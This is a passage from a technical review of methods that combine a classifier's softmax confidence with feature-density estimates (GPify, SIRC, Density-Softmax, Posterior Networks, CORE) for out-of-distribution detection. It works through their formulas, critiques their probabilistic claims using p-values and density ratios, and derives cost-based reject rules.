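As the density rises, the probabilities approach the class probabilities the flows imply at z, and as it falls to zero, they approach 1/C. Charpentier and colleagues don't need OOD examples to get this behaviour. Each class density must integrate to 1, so a flow that assigns high density to the training data has little probability left for other regions.

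The formula can also be written as a weighted average:

w · p(c | z) + (1 − w)/C, with w = N·p(z) / [C + N·p(z)]

Here N is the size of the whole training set and p(z) is the density of all classes together. GPify has the same form, with the likelihood percentile in place of w, but the two weights behave differently on ordinary inputs. In a region dense with training data, w is close to 1 and rises further as N grows. A Posterior Network therefore becomes more confident with more training data, as a GP does, but GPify does not.

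A Posterior Network also outputs the total count, and GPify has no equivalent. With two classes, counts of 200 and 200 give each class a probability of ½, and so do counts of zero. An operator can tell from the total that the first input is a familiar kind of ambiguous animal and the second is unlike anything in training.

The counts change with the units of z, so they are not literal. If the encoder doubled each of ten coordinates, every count would fall by a factor of 1,024. Charpentier and colleagues add a batch normalization layer after the encoder, which rescales each coordinate to a standard mean and spread. They found that this layer made training more stable.

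A Posterior Network trains the encoder and the flows together. Its loss is the average cross-entropy over lists of class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, minus a small multiple of that distribution's entropy, which discourages needlessly narrow distributions. The paper also tests fitting the flows to an encoder that is already trained. On Sensorless Drive, a dataset with 49 measurements per example, this gave 98.4% accuracy, against 98.0% for joint training. But OOD detection with the total count fell from 88.7% to 71.8%, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Without batch normalization, accuracy fell to 15.1%. These results are old and come from small networks, but they suggest that a Posterior Network is harder to add to a finished classifier than GPify is.

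### SIRC: a penalty for low density

SIRC is more reluctant to overrule the softmax. Xia and Bouganis wanted to keep its ability to separate correct from wrong ID predictions, and to bring in a second score mainly where that score is unusually low. Their formula is

SIRC = −(s1max − s1) · (1 + exp(−b(s2 − a)))

The first score, s1, can be the MSP, whose maximum s1max is 1. The first bracket is then 1 − MSP, the total softmax probability of all classes other than the predicted one. The second score, s2, should be lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. The second bracket is always above 1 and grows as s2 falls, so it magnifies the uncertainty in the first bracket.

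By default, a is the mean of s2 on ID data minus three standard deviations, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. The second bracket then depends only on how many standard deviations s2 lies from its ID mean.

| s2, in standard deviations from the ID mean | Second bracket |
|---|---|
| +1 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 1.05 |
| −3 | 2.0 |
| −5 | 8.4 |
| −8 | 149 |

For most ID inputs the bracket barely changes, so SIRC ranks them almost exactly as the MSP does. GPify ranks a photograph with an MSP of 0.60 and a percentile of 0.9 above one with an MSP of 0.95 and a percentile of 0.5. If s2 is a flow's log-likelihood and is normally distributed on ID data, SIRC scores them −0.41 and −0.05 respectively, which reverses the order.

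For s2, Xia and Bouganis used either the sum of the absolute values in the feature vector or a measure of how far the vector lies outside the directions in which ID features mostly vary. Neither uses a flow, but Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues later tested SIRC with the log-likelihood from their flow as s2. That version combines the same two quantities as GPify, so it is a direct alternative.

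Xia and Bouganis also give two reasons for rejecting the plain product s1 · s2. The first is that adding a constant to s2 changes how the product ranks inputs, since scores of 1 and 2 differ by a factor of two but scores of 101 and 102 differ by only about 1%. GPify avoids this problem because a percentile depends only on order. The second is that a product separates correct from wrong predictions poorly when s1 is high. This does apply to GPify, where an ordinary difference in percentile can reverse the ranking of two inputs with MSPs of 0.99 and 0.90.

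SIRC has the opposite weakness. When the predicted class's logit is well ahead of the others, 1 − MSP shrinks by a factor of about e (2.72) for each extra unit of lead. When s2 is well below a, the second bracket grows by about the same factor for each standard deviation that s2 falls. One extra unit of lead therefore cancels a fall of one standard deviation in s2.

In the background section's one-dimensional example, the penguin's spitz logit was 10 units ahead and its MSP was 0.99995. For SIRC to rank it below an average ID photograph with an MSP of 0.90, its s2 would have to be nearly 11 standard deviations below the ID mean. A flow's log-likelihood has no lower limit and may well fall that far, but nothing in SIRC guarantees that it will fall faster than 1 − MSP shrinks.

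### Density-Softmax: scaling the logits

Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, apply the density before the softmax instead of after it. If v(i) is the logit of class i and d(z) is the density of the feature vector, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the probability of class i is

exp(d(z) · v(i)) / [exp(d(z) · v(1)) + … + exp(d(z) · v(K))]

This is temperature scaling with a separate temperature, 1/d(z), for each input. At d(z) = 1 the softmax is unchanged. As d(z) approaches 0, the scaled logits approach 0 and each class's probability approaches 1/K.

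Training has three stages:

1. Bui and Liu train the classifier with the usual cross-entropy plus a gradient penalty, λ(‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)², where f is the part of the network that computes the features and ‖∇f(x)‖ measures how fast they change with the input.
2. They freeze f and fit a flow to the features of the training images. To get d(z), they divide each density by the highest density of any training image.
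3. They retrain the last layer with d(z) multiplying the logits, so that its weights suit the new formula. This took 10 passes through the data for the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two for ImageNet.

The gradient penalty is meant to make f 1-Lipschitz, so that two images are never farther apart in feature space than they are as images, and a slight change to an image can't move its features far. But the penalty acts only on the training images, and Bui and Liu acknowledge that they cannot verify the property for the whole network. Their upper bound on how much the network can stretch distances was about 4.5 million without the penalty and 2.8 million with it, while the target was 1. The true values may be much lower, so these bounds don't refute the property, but they are far too high to confirm it.

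A stronger penalty also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, from 96.0% with λ = 0.0001 to 95.0% with λ = 1. The third stage, which retrains the last layer, made a small difference at λ = 1. Leaving it out lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 94.8% and raised the ECE from 0.015 to 0.017.

Dividing by the highest training density can shrink an ordinary image's logits far too much. Suppose the flow maps ID features exactly to a standard Gaussian and changes volume by the same factor everywhere. In 640 dimensions, the length of Bui and Liu's CIFAR feature vectors, a typical image then has about 10⁻³⁰ times the highest density among 50,000 training images. Multiplying its logits by 10⁻³⁰ would give every class the same probability. Bui and Liu list a "scale range" of −[0.4, 0.3] for ImageNet, so they presumably compress the log-densities into a narrow band. If the band runs from −0.4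 to −0.3, the multiplier varies only between 0.67 and 0.74 on the data used to set it. How much Density-Softmax lowers confidence then depends heavily on the choice of range.

The proof that predictions become uniform far from the data also has a gap. It relies on a lemma that the density tends to zero there, but Bui and Liu state the lemma only for Gaussian mixtures and radial flows, a simple type of flow. Their experiments use flows with coupling layers.

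Bui and Liu consider NatPN (2022), a successor to Posterior Networks, the method closest to their Density-Softmax. Both fit one density to the features of all classes together, instead of one flow per class. The main difference is that NatPN needs a prior, like the one imaginary animal per class, and Bui and Liu argue that a badly chosen prior can hurt its predictions. Density-Softmax has no prior, but its scale range seems to play a similar role, since it also determines how much density counts as enough.

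### Weighted sums of standardized scores

A sum has the form s1 + c · s2, where the user chooses the weight c. The log joint density, log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x), has this form, but its second term varies far more than its first. Standardizing the scores removes this imbalance by subtracting each score's mean on ID data and dividing by its standard deviation before adding.

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, do this with two scores computed from a trained classifier, without a flow or retraining. The first is the energy score, log[exp(v(1)) + … + exp(v(C))]. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same MSP as logits of −8, −9 and −10, but their energy scores are 2.4 and −7.6.

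For the second score, Yang and colleagues split the feature vector z into two perpendicular parts: a component along the predicted class's weight vector, which determines that class's logit, and a residual, which doesn't affect it. They found that the residuals of ID images from the same class tend to point in a similar direction. They average this direction over each class's training images, then score a new image by the cosine of the angle between its residual and the average for its predicted class. An image of a penguin may have the same spitz logit as an image of a spitz, but its residual will probably point in a different direction. For ImageNet, about 13 images per class were enough to estimate the average directions.

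CORE is then

CORE = (energy − mean energy) / s.d. of energy + (cosine − mean cosine) / s.d. of cosine

with the means and standard deviations measured on ID training data. Yang and colleagues say that the sum provides "OR semantics", meaning that it flags an input if either score is unusually low. This is only loosely true. An input three standard deviations below the mean on one score and three above it on the other gets a total of 0, exactly the ID average. Taking the lower of the two scores would follow the "or" more strictly, but when they tried a smooth version of the minimum, the average AUROC for separating ID from OOD images was 83.8%, against 84.9% for the sum. Letting one score make up for the other seems to have been useful in their tests.

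How a sum behaves at extreme values depends on which of its terms are bounded. In CORE, the cosine cannot fall below −1 but the energy has no upper limit, so a high enough energy can outweigh any residual. In a sum of the MSP and a flow's log-likelihood, the MSP cannot exceed 1 but the log-likelihood has no lower limit, so a sufficiently unfamiliar input ranks at the bottom whatever its MSP. Whether to use a sum at all depends on how serious the different mistakes are.

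### The same input in three formulas

If a three-class classifier outputs logits of 5, 1 and 0, its MSP is 0.976. With a scaled density of 0.1, Density-Softmax scales the logits to 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and the largest probability becomes 0.44. With a percentile of 0.1, GPify gives (0.976 − 0.333) × 0.1 + 0.333, or 0.40.

The similarity of these results is partly a coincidence, because a percentile of 0.1 means that one ID input in ten is at least as rare as this one, while a scaled density of 0.1 means that this input's density is a tenth of the highest density in training. If the data follow a Gaussian and we scale by the density at its centre, an input at the 0.1 percentile has a scaled density of 0.26 in one dimension, 0.1 in two dimensions and 0.0003 in ten, so the two numbers agree only in two dimensions.

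For SIRC, we need s2 in standard deviations. If the log-likelihoods of ID data follow a normal distribution, a percentile of 0.1 lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, and the SIRC score is −0.0244 × 1.18, or −0.029. An input with an average log-likelihood and an MSP of 0.973 would get the same score. Being among the rarest tenth of inputs thus has the same effect in SIRC as lowering the MSP by 0.003, while in GPify it removes most of the margin over a blind guess.

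The table adds other values and a second input whose logits are 20, 0 and 0. "Rarity" is the percentile in GPify and SIRC, and the scaled density in Density-Softmax.

| Logits | MSP | Rarity | GPify | Density-Softmax | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.82 | −0.026 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | −0.029 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.051 |
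| 20, 0, 0 | 1.000 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.000 |
| 20, 0, 0 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.000 |

The last row shows the main difference between the formulas. When the MSP is exactly 1, the first bracket of SIRC is zero, so the score stays at its maximum however low the density falls. The GPify score falls to 1/C as the percentile goes to 0, whatever the MSP. SIRC therefore ranks the input in the last row above those in the first three, while GPify ranks it below those in the first two.

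In exact arithmetic, a softmax probability is always below 1, but rounding can make it exactly 1. In the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning, this happens to the MSP once the largest logit exceeds the others by about 17. Such a gap is realistic far from the training data, where logits can grow without limit.

Density-Softmax lies between the two. At a fixed density, larger logits can still push its confidence back towards 1, as in the fourth row, where it is 0.79. With three classes and a percentile of 0.1, GPify's confidence cannot exceed 0.40, whatever the logits. This limit helps with the penguin but hurts with the spitz in the red woolly hat.

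### Changing the class or only the confidence

GPify, SIRC and CORE assign a confidence score to a trained classifier's prediction without changing the predicted class. A system can therefore use them to reject a prediction but not to correct it.

The joint density doesn't reorder the classes for a given input either, because it multiplies all their probabilities by the same p(x). In a hybrid model, however, training on the density also shapes the features, so the model may predict different classes than a purely discriminative one would. The rising error on MNIST is a sign of this. The top class can also change when an input's density falls below the rejection threshold, because the model then outputs the class shares in the training data, which puts the most common class first.

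Density-Softmax multiplies all of an input's logits by the same positive number, the density, which preserves their order. Bui and Liu therefore argue that their method keeps the accuracy of the standard softmax. The argument holds for a fixed set of weights, but their procedure adds a gradient penalty and then retrains the last layer, and either step can change a prediction. If the density is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, all classes tie and the predicted class is arbitrary.

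Posterior Networks have no separate softmax classifier, so they predict the class with the largest count, and the counts come from the flows. Adding one imaginary observation to every class doesn't change the order. A poor density estimate in GPify or SIRC can only make the confidence wrong, but in a Posterior Network it can also produce the wrong class.

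## Theory: what probability the combined score can stand for

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues describe GPify as "probabilistically sound", so a score of 0.8 should be the probability of some event. The natural candidate is that the predicted class is correct, allowing for the chance that the input is OOD. GPify has the same form as the formula for this probability, but it uses a likelihood percentile in place of the probability that the input is ID.

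### The mixture of ID and OOD predictions

Suppose every input x comes from either the ID distribution or an OOD distribution. By the law of total probability, the probability of class y is an average over the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is for this x:

p(y | x) = p(y | x, in) · p(in | x) + p(y | x, out) · p(out | x)

Softmax estimates p(y | x, in), because the classifier learned only from ID data. Nothing in its training determines p(y | x, out). Meinke and Hein set it to 1/C for each of the C classes, on the grounds that OOD data typically have no relation to the classes. Since p(out | x) is 1 − p(in | x), the probability of the predicted class becomes

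p(in | x) · MSP + [1 − p(in | x)] / C

With two classes and an MSP of 0.98, this gives 0.975 for a spitz with p(in | x) = 0.99 and 0.505 for a penguin with p(in | x) = 0.01.

GPify can be written as Pr · MSP + (1 − Pr)/C, which is the same formula with the likelihood percentile Pr(x) in place of p(in | x). GPify is therefore this probability only if the percentile is the probability that x is ID. The percentile instead measures how x's likelihood ranks among the likelihoods of ID data, although Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues say it is the probability that x is ID.

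### A percentile is a p-value

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if a null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that x is ID, and the result is the likelihood of x under the flow. Pr(x) estimates how often an ID input would have a likelihood this low or lower, so it is a p-value. Outlier detection often uses the same null hypothesis, as in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026).

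Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare an input's score with the scores of n reference samples that played no part in training the scoring function:

p-value = (1 + number of reference samples with scores no higher than that of x) / (n + 1)

GPify omits the 1 that the p-value formula adds to both the numerator and the denominator. The difference matters only at the bottom of the scale, where an input less likely than every reference sample gets a percentile of 0 but a p-value of 1/(n + 1). An ID input has a 1/(n + 1) chance of falling there.

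If x is ID, its likelihood and the n reference likelihoods are n + 1 draws from the same distribution, so x is equally likely to take any rank among them. Without ties, the p-value is therefore uniform on 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states the result as bounds on the probability that an ID input gets a p-value of β or less, which is at most β and greater than β − 1/(n + 1).

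This result needs a reference set of ID data that the flow has not seen, and Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues did not use one in their main experiments. Bates and colleagues also point out that the guarantee is an average over possible reference sets. With a single set of 100 images, the share of ID inputs with p-values of 0.1 or less will typically be between 7% and 13%, narrowing to between about 9.5% and 10.5% with 4,000 images.

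A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. For example, suppose all the penguins in a set of 1,000 photographs have percentiles of 0.05 or less. By construction, so do 5% of the ID photographs.

| Penguins among the 1,000 | ID photographs at 0.05 or less | Penguins at 0.05 or less | Share of these that are ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 49.5 | 10 | 83% |
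| 500 | 25 | 500 | 5% |

The percentiles are equally low in all three rows, but the probability that such a photograph is ID ranges from 5% to 100%.

### Under-confidence on ordinary inputs

Because ID percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5. Suppose a 100-class model is right on 90% of ID images and has an average MSP of 0.9. If the MSP and the percentile are independent, GPify's average score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.455. Anyone who read the scores as probabilities of being correct would expect the model to be wrong on 54.5% of ID images, but it is wrong on 10%.

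The MSP and the percentile are probably not independent. Unusual images may well have lower values of both, and this correlation would raise the average. But the increase can't be large, because the average would be only 0.505 even if the MSP were 1 for every image.

The ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence, so it is at least 0.445 on ID data in the independent case. OOD inputs narrow the gap because they lower the accuracy more than the average score. If every OOD input had a percentile of 0, and so a score of 0.01, the average score would match overall accuracy only if about 98% of the inputs were OOD.

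Sampling the reference set with a larger standard deviation would reduce the under-confidence. However, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues tuned the standard deviation by how well the scores rank predictions, which does not correct scores that are too high or too low overall.

### What p(in | x) requires

Bayes' rule gives

p(in | x) = p(x | in) · p(in) / [p(x | in) · p(in) + p(x | out) · p(out)]

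and dividing the top and bottom by p(x | in) · p(in) simplifies this to

p(in | x) = 1 / [1 + λ · r(x)]

where λ = p(out)/p(in) is the number of OOD inputs for every ID input, and r(x) = p(x | out)/p(x | in) is the density ratio. The flow estimates only p(x | in). The user still needs an OOD density and a value for λ.

| Density ratio r(x) | p(in \| x) if 1% of inputs are OOD | p(in \| x) if 50% are OOD |
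|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Meinke and Hein consider two kinds of OOD density. The cautious option is the least informative density, which is uniform for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They instead fit a density to 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures, as a stand-in for all possible images. They used mixtures of Gaussians for both the ID and the OOD density because they saw no direct way to control a flow's likelihood far from its training data. They set λ to 1 in their experiments, although they say that in principle it should reflect the harm done by over-confident predictions. In Bayes' rule, however, λ is a ratio of frequencies, and the harm matters afterwards, when someone decides what to do with the probability.

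One can also learn p(in | x) without modelling either density. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) train a second network to tell ID images from a collection of OOD images. They put its output into the mixture formula, so their final confidence has GPify's form with an estimated probability as the weight. Their training gives ID and OOD images equal weight, which amounts to assuming λ = 1. They call this "highly conservative" and note that it tends to make p(in | x) quite low.

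The network's raw output is the logarithm of the odds that x is ID, so correcting for a different λ only requires adding a constant to it. Suppose the network gives p(in | x) = 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4. If only 1% of inputs will be OOD in use, the odds are 99 times as high, or 24.75 to 1, and p(in | x) becomes 0.96.

Both methods use OOD images. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) write in *Generalized ODIN* that without them "there is no principled way" to learn p(in | x), so one has to make assumptions instead. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues assume that only ID data are available, partly because OOD data are impractical to collect in some fields, such as recognizing what a person intends to do. That is a fair reason not to train on OOD data, but they still need an assumption about such data.

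Such an assumption is implicit in Posterior Networks. Their weight, N·p(z) / [C + N·p(z)], is what Bayes' rule gives if the OOD density is the same everywhere in feature space and λ times that density equals C/N. As the training set grows, the weight therefore changes as if OOD inputs were becoming rarer.

#### Turning a percentile into a probability

A percentile can become a probability with less information than a full OOD density. Among ID inputs, the percentile q is uniform on [0, 1], so its density is 1. Let h(q) be the density of the percentiles of OOD inputs. Then

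p(in | q) = 1 / [1 + λ · h(q)]

In the example with 10 penguins among 1,000 photographs, λ is 10/990. If the penguins' percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, h is 20 in that range and p(in | q) is 0.83, as in the table. Above 0.05, h is zero and p(in | q) is 1. A rough histogram of OOD percentiles and a guess at λ would be enough to estimate p(in | q).

GPify uses q as the weight. This is correct only if λ · h(q) equals 1/q − 1 at every q. Because h is a density, the area under λ · h is λ, but the area under 1/q − 1 between 0 and 1 is infinite. So if ID percentiles are uniform, no mixture of ID and OOD inputs makes the percentile equal to p(in | x) everywhere.

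With a finite reference set, the required ratio of OOD to ID inputs is finite, but the requirements are still unrealistic. For 4,000 reference samples and the p-value formula of Bates and colleagues, there would have to be about 7.9 OOD inputs for every ID input, and the percentiles of the OOD inputs would have to follow one particular distribution.

### The joint-probability reading

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues read the GPify score as the joint probability that x is ID and the predicted class is right. By the product rule, that probability is

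p(y | x, in) · p(in | x)

which is only the first term of the mixture. It falls to 0 as p(in | x) falls to 0, while GPify falls to 1/C. The formula and the interpretation therefore disagree, even if the percentile really were p(in | x).

Hsu and colleagues use the joint probability to explain why classifiers are overconfident. Suppose an OOD input has a p(in | x) of 0.1 and a joint probability of 0.09 for its top class. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of that class given that the input is ID, which is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. With the same class probability of 0.9 and p(in | x) of 0.1, GPify's formula for two classes gives 0.09 + 0.45 = 0.54, six times the joint probability.

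Which of the two is better depends on how often predictions on OOD inputs are correct. In tests with unknown classes, every such prediction is wrong, so the probability of a correct prediction is exactly the joint probability, and the 1/C floor is too high. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues also use the fact that these predictions are always wrong in their argument against ECE. With 100 classes, the floor adds at most 0.01 to the score. With two classes, it can add as much as 0.5, so an OOD input such as a penguin gets a score of about one half for a prediction that cannot be right.

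The floor arises because the C class probabilities must sum to one. If the classifier had an extra outcome for "none of these", all of 1 − p(in | x) could be assigned to it, and each of the C classes would keep its joint probability. Without that outcome, the mixture divides 1 − p(in | x) equally among the C classes, even though all of them are wrong for an out-of-distribution input.

Under covariate shift the floor can be too low instead. Hsu and colleagues distinguish new classes from familiar classes in a new form, such as a cartoon or a sketch. A sketch of a spitz is OOD for a classifier trained on photographs, but the classifier may still classify it correctly. The 2022 paper on SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, makes a similar concession about unknown classes that are close to known ones. CIFAR-10 has no pickup truck class, but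 it does have a truck class, so a non-uniform prediction is still sensible.

The floor can also change how inputs rank. With two classes, an input with an MSP of 0.55 and a percentile of 0.9 has a product of 0.495, while one with an MSP of 0.95 and a percentile of 0.3 has a product of 0.285. GPify ranks the second input higher, with scores of 0.545 and 0.635, because it multiplies the percentile by the MSP's margin over one half.

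Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues added the shift to tell an ordinary fox from a penguin, but they needed it only because the sigmoid gave the probability of "spitz". With the MSP in place of the sigmoid, the plain product is enough to separate the two. An ordinary fox with an MSP of 0.98 and a percentile of 0.8 has a product of 0.784, while the penguin's is 0.001. The plain product also fits the joint-probability reading better. The shift still provides the resemblance to a GP and a set of class scores that sum to one.

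#### In defence of GPify

GPify is easier to defend as an index of confidence than as a probability. It is bounded, never exceeds the MSP, and rises when either the MSP or the percentile rises. Its components are also easy to interpret. For example, a percentile of 0.02 means that about 2% of ID inputs are at least as rare as the input being scored. Computing the percentile requires no OOD data and no assumption about how common OOD inputs will be.

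Ranking inputs by percentile also has some theoretical support. If the OOD density is the same everywhere in feature space, p(in | x) always rises with the flow's density, so the percentile and p(in | x) rank inputs the same way.

Multiplying by the MSP may break that agreement, because a product depends on the size of its factors as well as their order. Suppose percentiles of 0.5 and 0.9 both correspond to a p(in | x) of 0.99, which is plausible when few inputs are OOD. With 100 classes, the mixture formula then gives 0.94 to an input with an MSP of 0.95 and a percentile of 0.5, and 0.59 to one with an MSP of 0.60 and a percentile of 0.9. GPify gives them 0.48 and 0.54, which reverses their order.

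### Density depends on the coordinates

The defence relied on an OOD density that is flat in feature space. But whether a density is flat and whether an input counts as rare both depend on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this is a problem even when the true ID density is known exactly.

Suppose each input is a single number x between 0 and 1, with density p(x) = 2x. At x = 0.1 the density is 0.2. Only inputs below 0.1 have a lower density, and they make up 0.1² = 1% of the data, so the percentile is 0.01.

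Now suppose someone records u = x² instead. This loses no information, since x is the square root of u. By the change-of-variables formula, the density of u is 2x divided by the derivative of x², which is also 2x, so the new density is 1 everywhere. All inputs now tie, and because GPify counts ties as "no higher", the percentile of the same input becomes 1. With 100 classes and an MSP of 0.95, its GPify score rises from 0.02 to 0.95.

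Recording x³ reverses the ranking. The density becomes 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x), which is highest for the smallest x, so the input at 0.1 gets a percentile of 0.99.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is general. If a density is positive everywhere on a convex space, then for almost any positive function, an invertible change of coordinates exists that makes the new density equal to that function. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They conclude that density alone cannot define an outlier, and propose that, given unlimited data, an invertible change of coordinates should not affect which points a detector classifies as outliers.

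They also construct an example with pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, and about one in a thousand is white. The blacks occupy a region of colour space 1,000 times as large as the whites' region, so both have a density of about 0.001. A few pixels are a particular dark grey, with a density of 0.0001. A person would probably pick out the white pixels as odd, but a density threshold can reject only the dark grey ones.

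Using ranks protects GPify from some changes of coordinates. If someone multiplies every feature by ten, or applies any other invertible linear map, all densities change by the same factor and the percentiles stay the same. A nonlinear map, such as taking the square root of each feature, changes densities by different factors at different points, so it can change the percentiles.

The percentile remains a valid p-value in all these coordinates, in the sense that at most about 5% of ID inputs get 0.05 or less. The coordinates affect which inputs get low values, including whether penguins do. Nobody chooses a classifier's feature space with this in mind, but it may still suit density estimation well because training separates the classes. Only experiments can show whether it does.

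Density ratios do not have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies the ID and OOD densities at a point by the same factor. Suppose OOD inputs are uniform in x, with density 1. At x = 0.1, the ratio of OOD to ID density is 1/0.2 = 5. In terms of u, the OOD density is 1/(2x) = 5 and the ID density is 1, so the ratio is again 5. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, p(in | x) is 1/6 in both coordinates.

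The choice of coordinates matters again when someone chooses an OOD density, since a density that is uniform in x is not uniform in u. But it is then an explicit assumption that others can examine. Le Lan and Dinh cite an older interpretation in which thresholding a density is equivalent to thresholding a density ratio with a uniform OOD density. Under that interpretation, anyone who rejects inputs by their flow density is already assuming that OOD inputs are uniformly distributed in whatever coordinates the flow uses.

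### Density-Softmax and the minimax theorem

Bui and Liu make a stronger claim for Density-Softmax than Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues make for GPify. They state as a theorem that Density-Softmax's predictions are the best possible in the worst case. The theorem builds on a result from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which treats prediction as a game. The model outputs class probabilities, and an opponent called "nature" then chooses the true class distribution on OOD inputs to maximize the model's loss.

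One loss they use is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the model predicts q(1), …, q(C) and class k is true, the loss is

q(1)² + … + q(C)² − 2·q(k) + 1

The loss is largest when the true class is the one with the smallest q(k). That q(k) is at most 1/C, and the sum of squares is at least 1/C, so the worst-case loss is at least 1/C − 2/C + 1 = 1 − 1/C. Only the uniform prediction achieves this minimum. With three classes, the uniform prediction has a loss of 0.67 whichever class is true, while a prediction of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a loss of 1.46 if the true class is one of those given 0.1.

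On ID inputs, the model should keep its learned prediction. Liu and colleagues combine the two cases into the mixture formula with a uniform second term, and extend the result to a family of losses that includes the log loss. Their result assumes that the probability of an input being ID can be estimated well, and the percentile does not solve that problem.

Both Liu et al. and Bui and Liu assume that ID and OOD inputs occupy separate regions. Then p(in | x) is either 0 or 1 for every x, and the mixture formula selects either the softmax or the uniform prediction. In their proof, Bui and Liu check Density-Softmax only at these two values, where a scaled density of 0 or 1 does give the right prediction.

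When the scaled density d is strictly between 0 and 1, scaling the logits does not generally give the mixture. The next table uses two classes and treats d as if it were p(in | x).

| Lead of the top logit | d | Density-Softmax | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The results are nearly the same when the lead is small and differ more as it grows. With two classes, Density-Softmax never gives a lower confidence than the mixture. No conversion of d alone can remove the difference, because its size also depends on the logits.

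In practice, the scaled density takes values between 0 and 1. Among the training images, only the densest has a scaled density of 1, and a flow with a Gaussian base gives every input a density above 0. In their proof of the ID case, Bui and Liu state that d tends to 1 as the distance to the training data tends to 0. But they define that distance as the average over all the training data, so it can reach 0 only if all the training features are identical.

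Le Lan and Dinh also doubt that ID and OOD images occupy separate regions, since adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either kind makes its density positive everywhere. Any formula that gives the softmax at one end and the uniform prediction at the other would pass the same test. GPify does, for example, with percentiles of 1 and 0, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer scaling the logits.

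Bui and Liu also claim, incorrectly, that if the ordinary softmax is overconfident in every bin, Density-Softmax cannot have a higher ECE. Their proof shows that multiplying the logits by d lowers confidence, but it does not rule out confidence falling far enough below accuracy to raise the ECE. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.90 on every input and an accuracy of 0.88, so its ECE is 0.02. If d is close to 0 for all of these inputs, confidence drops to about 0.50 and the ECE rises to 0.38.

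## Theory: the best rule for accepting or rejecting an input

Which predictions a system should accept depends on the loss assigned to each kind of mistake. If we knew the ID and OOD densities, we could derive the best rule from these losses in a few lines of algebra. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, and Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the same form from slightly different starting points, a weighted sum of two terms.

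### From costs to a rule

Franc and colleagues first assign a loss to every outcome. In the table, the loss for a wrong answer on an ID input is 1, although their theorem allows other losses.

| Input | Cost of answering | Cost of declining |
|---|---|---|
| ID, predicted class right | 0 | ε1 |
| ID, predicted class wrong | 1 | ε1 |
| OOD | ε2 | ε3 |

Their only requirement is that answering an OOD input costs more than declining it, so ε2 > ε3.

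Let r(x) be the chance that the predicted class is wrong if x is ID, which 1 − MSP estimates. Let g(x) be the density ratio, p(x | out)/p(x | in). The previous section called this ratio r, but this section follows the notation of Franc and colleagues. As before, λ is the number of OOD inputs per ID input.

The total cost is an average over inputs, so we can minimize it by choosing the cheaper action for each x separately. At a given x, there are λ · g(x) OOD inputs for every ID input. Per ID input, the expected costs are therefore

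answering: r(x) + λ · g(x) · ε2

declining: ε1 + λ · g(x) · ε3

The system should decline when answering costs more, which is when

r(x) + μ · g(x) > ε1, with μ = (ε2 − ε3) · λ

The classifier doesn't need to change, because the loss for answering an OOD input is ε2 whichever class is predicted. The best prediction is still the class that would be most probable if the input were ID.

Suppose 20% of inputs are OOD, so λ is 0.25. Every wrong answer costs 1, including any answer to an OOD input, and declining always costs 0.3. Then μ is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. Two inputs both have an MSP of 0.9, so r is 0.1 for each. The first has a density ratio of 0.1, so its sum is 0.12, which is below 0.3, and the system should answer. The second has a density ratio of 4, so its sum is 0.80, which is above 0.3, and the system should decline.

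Costs can be hard to set, partly because the different mistakes are often measured in different units. Franc and colleagues therefore also study two problems that use limits instead of costs. Both minimize the error rate on accepted ID inputs while requiring the system to accept at least a certain share of ID inputs. One problem also limits the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts, and the other limits the share of accepted inputs that are OOD. The best rule is still a threshold on r + μg, but μ now depends on the limits and on the two distributions.

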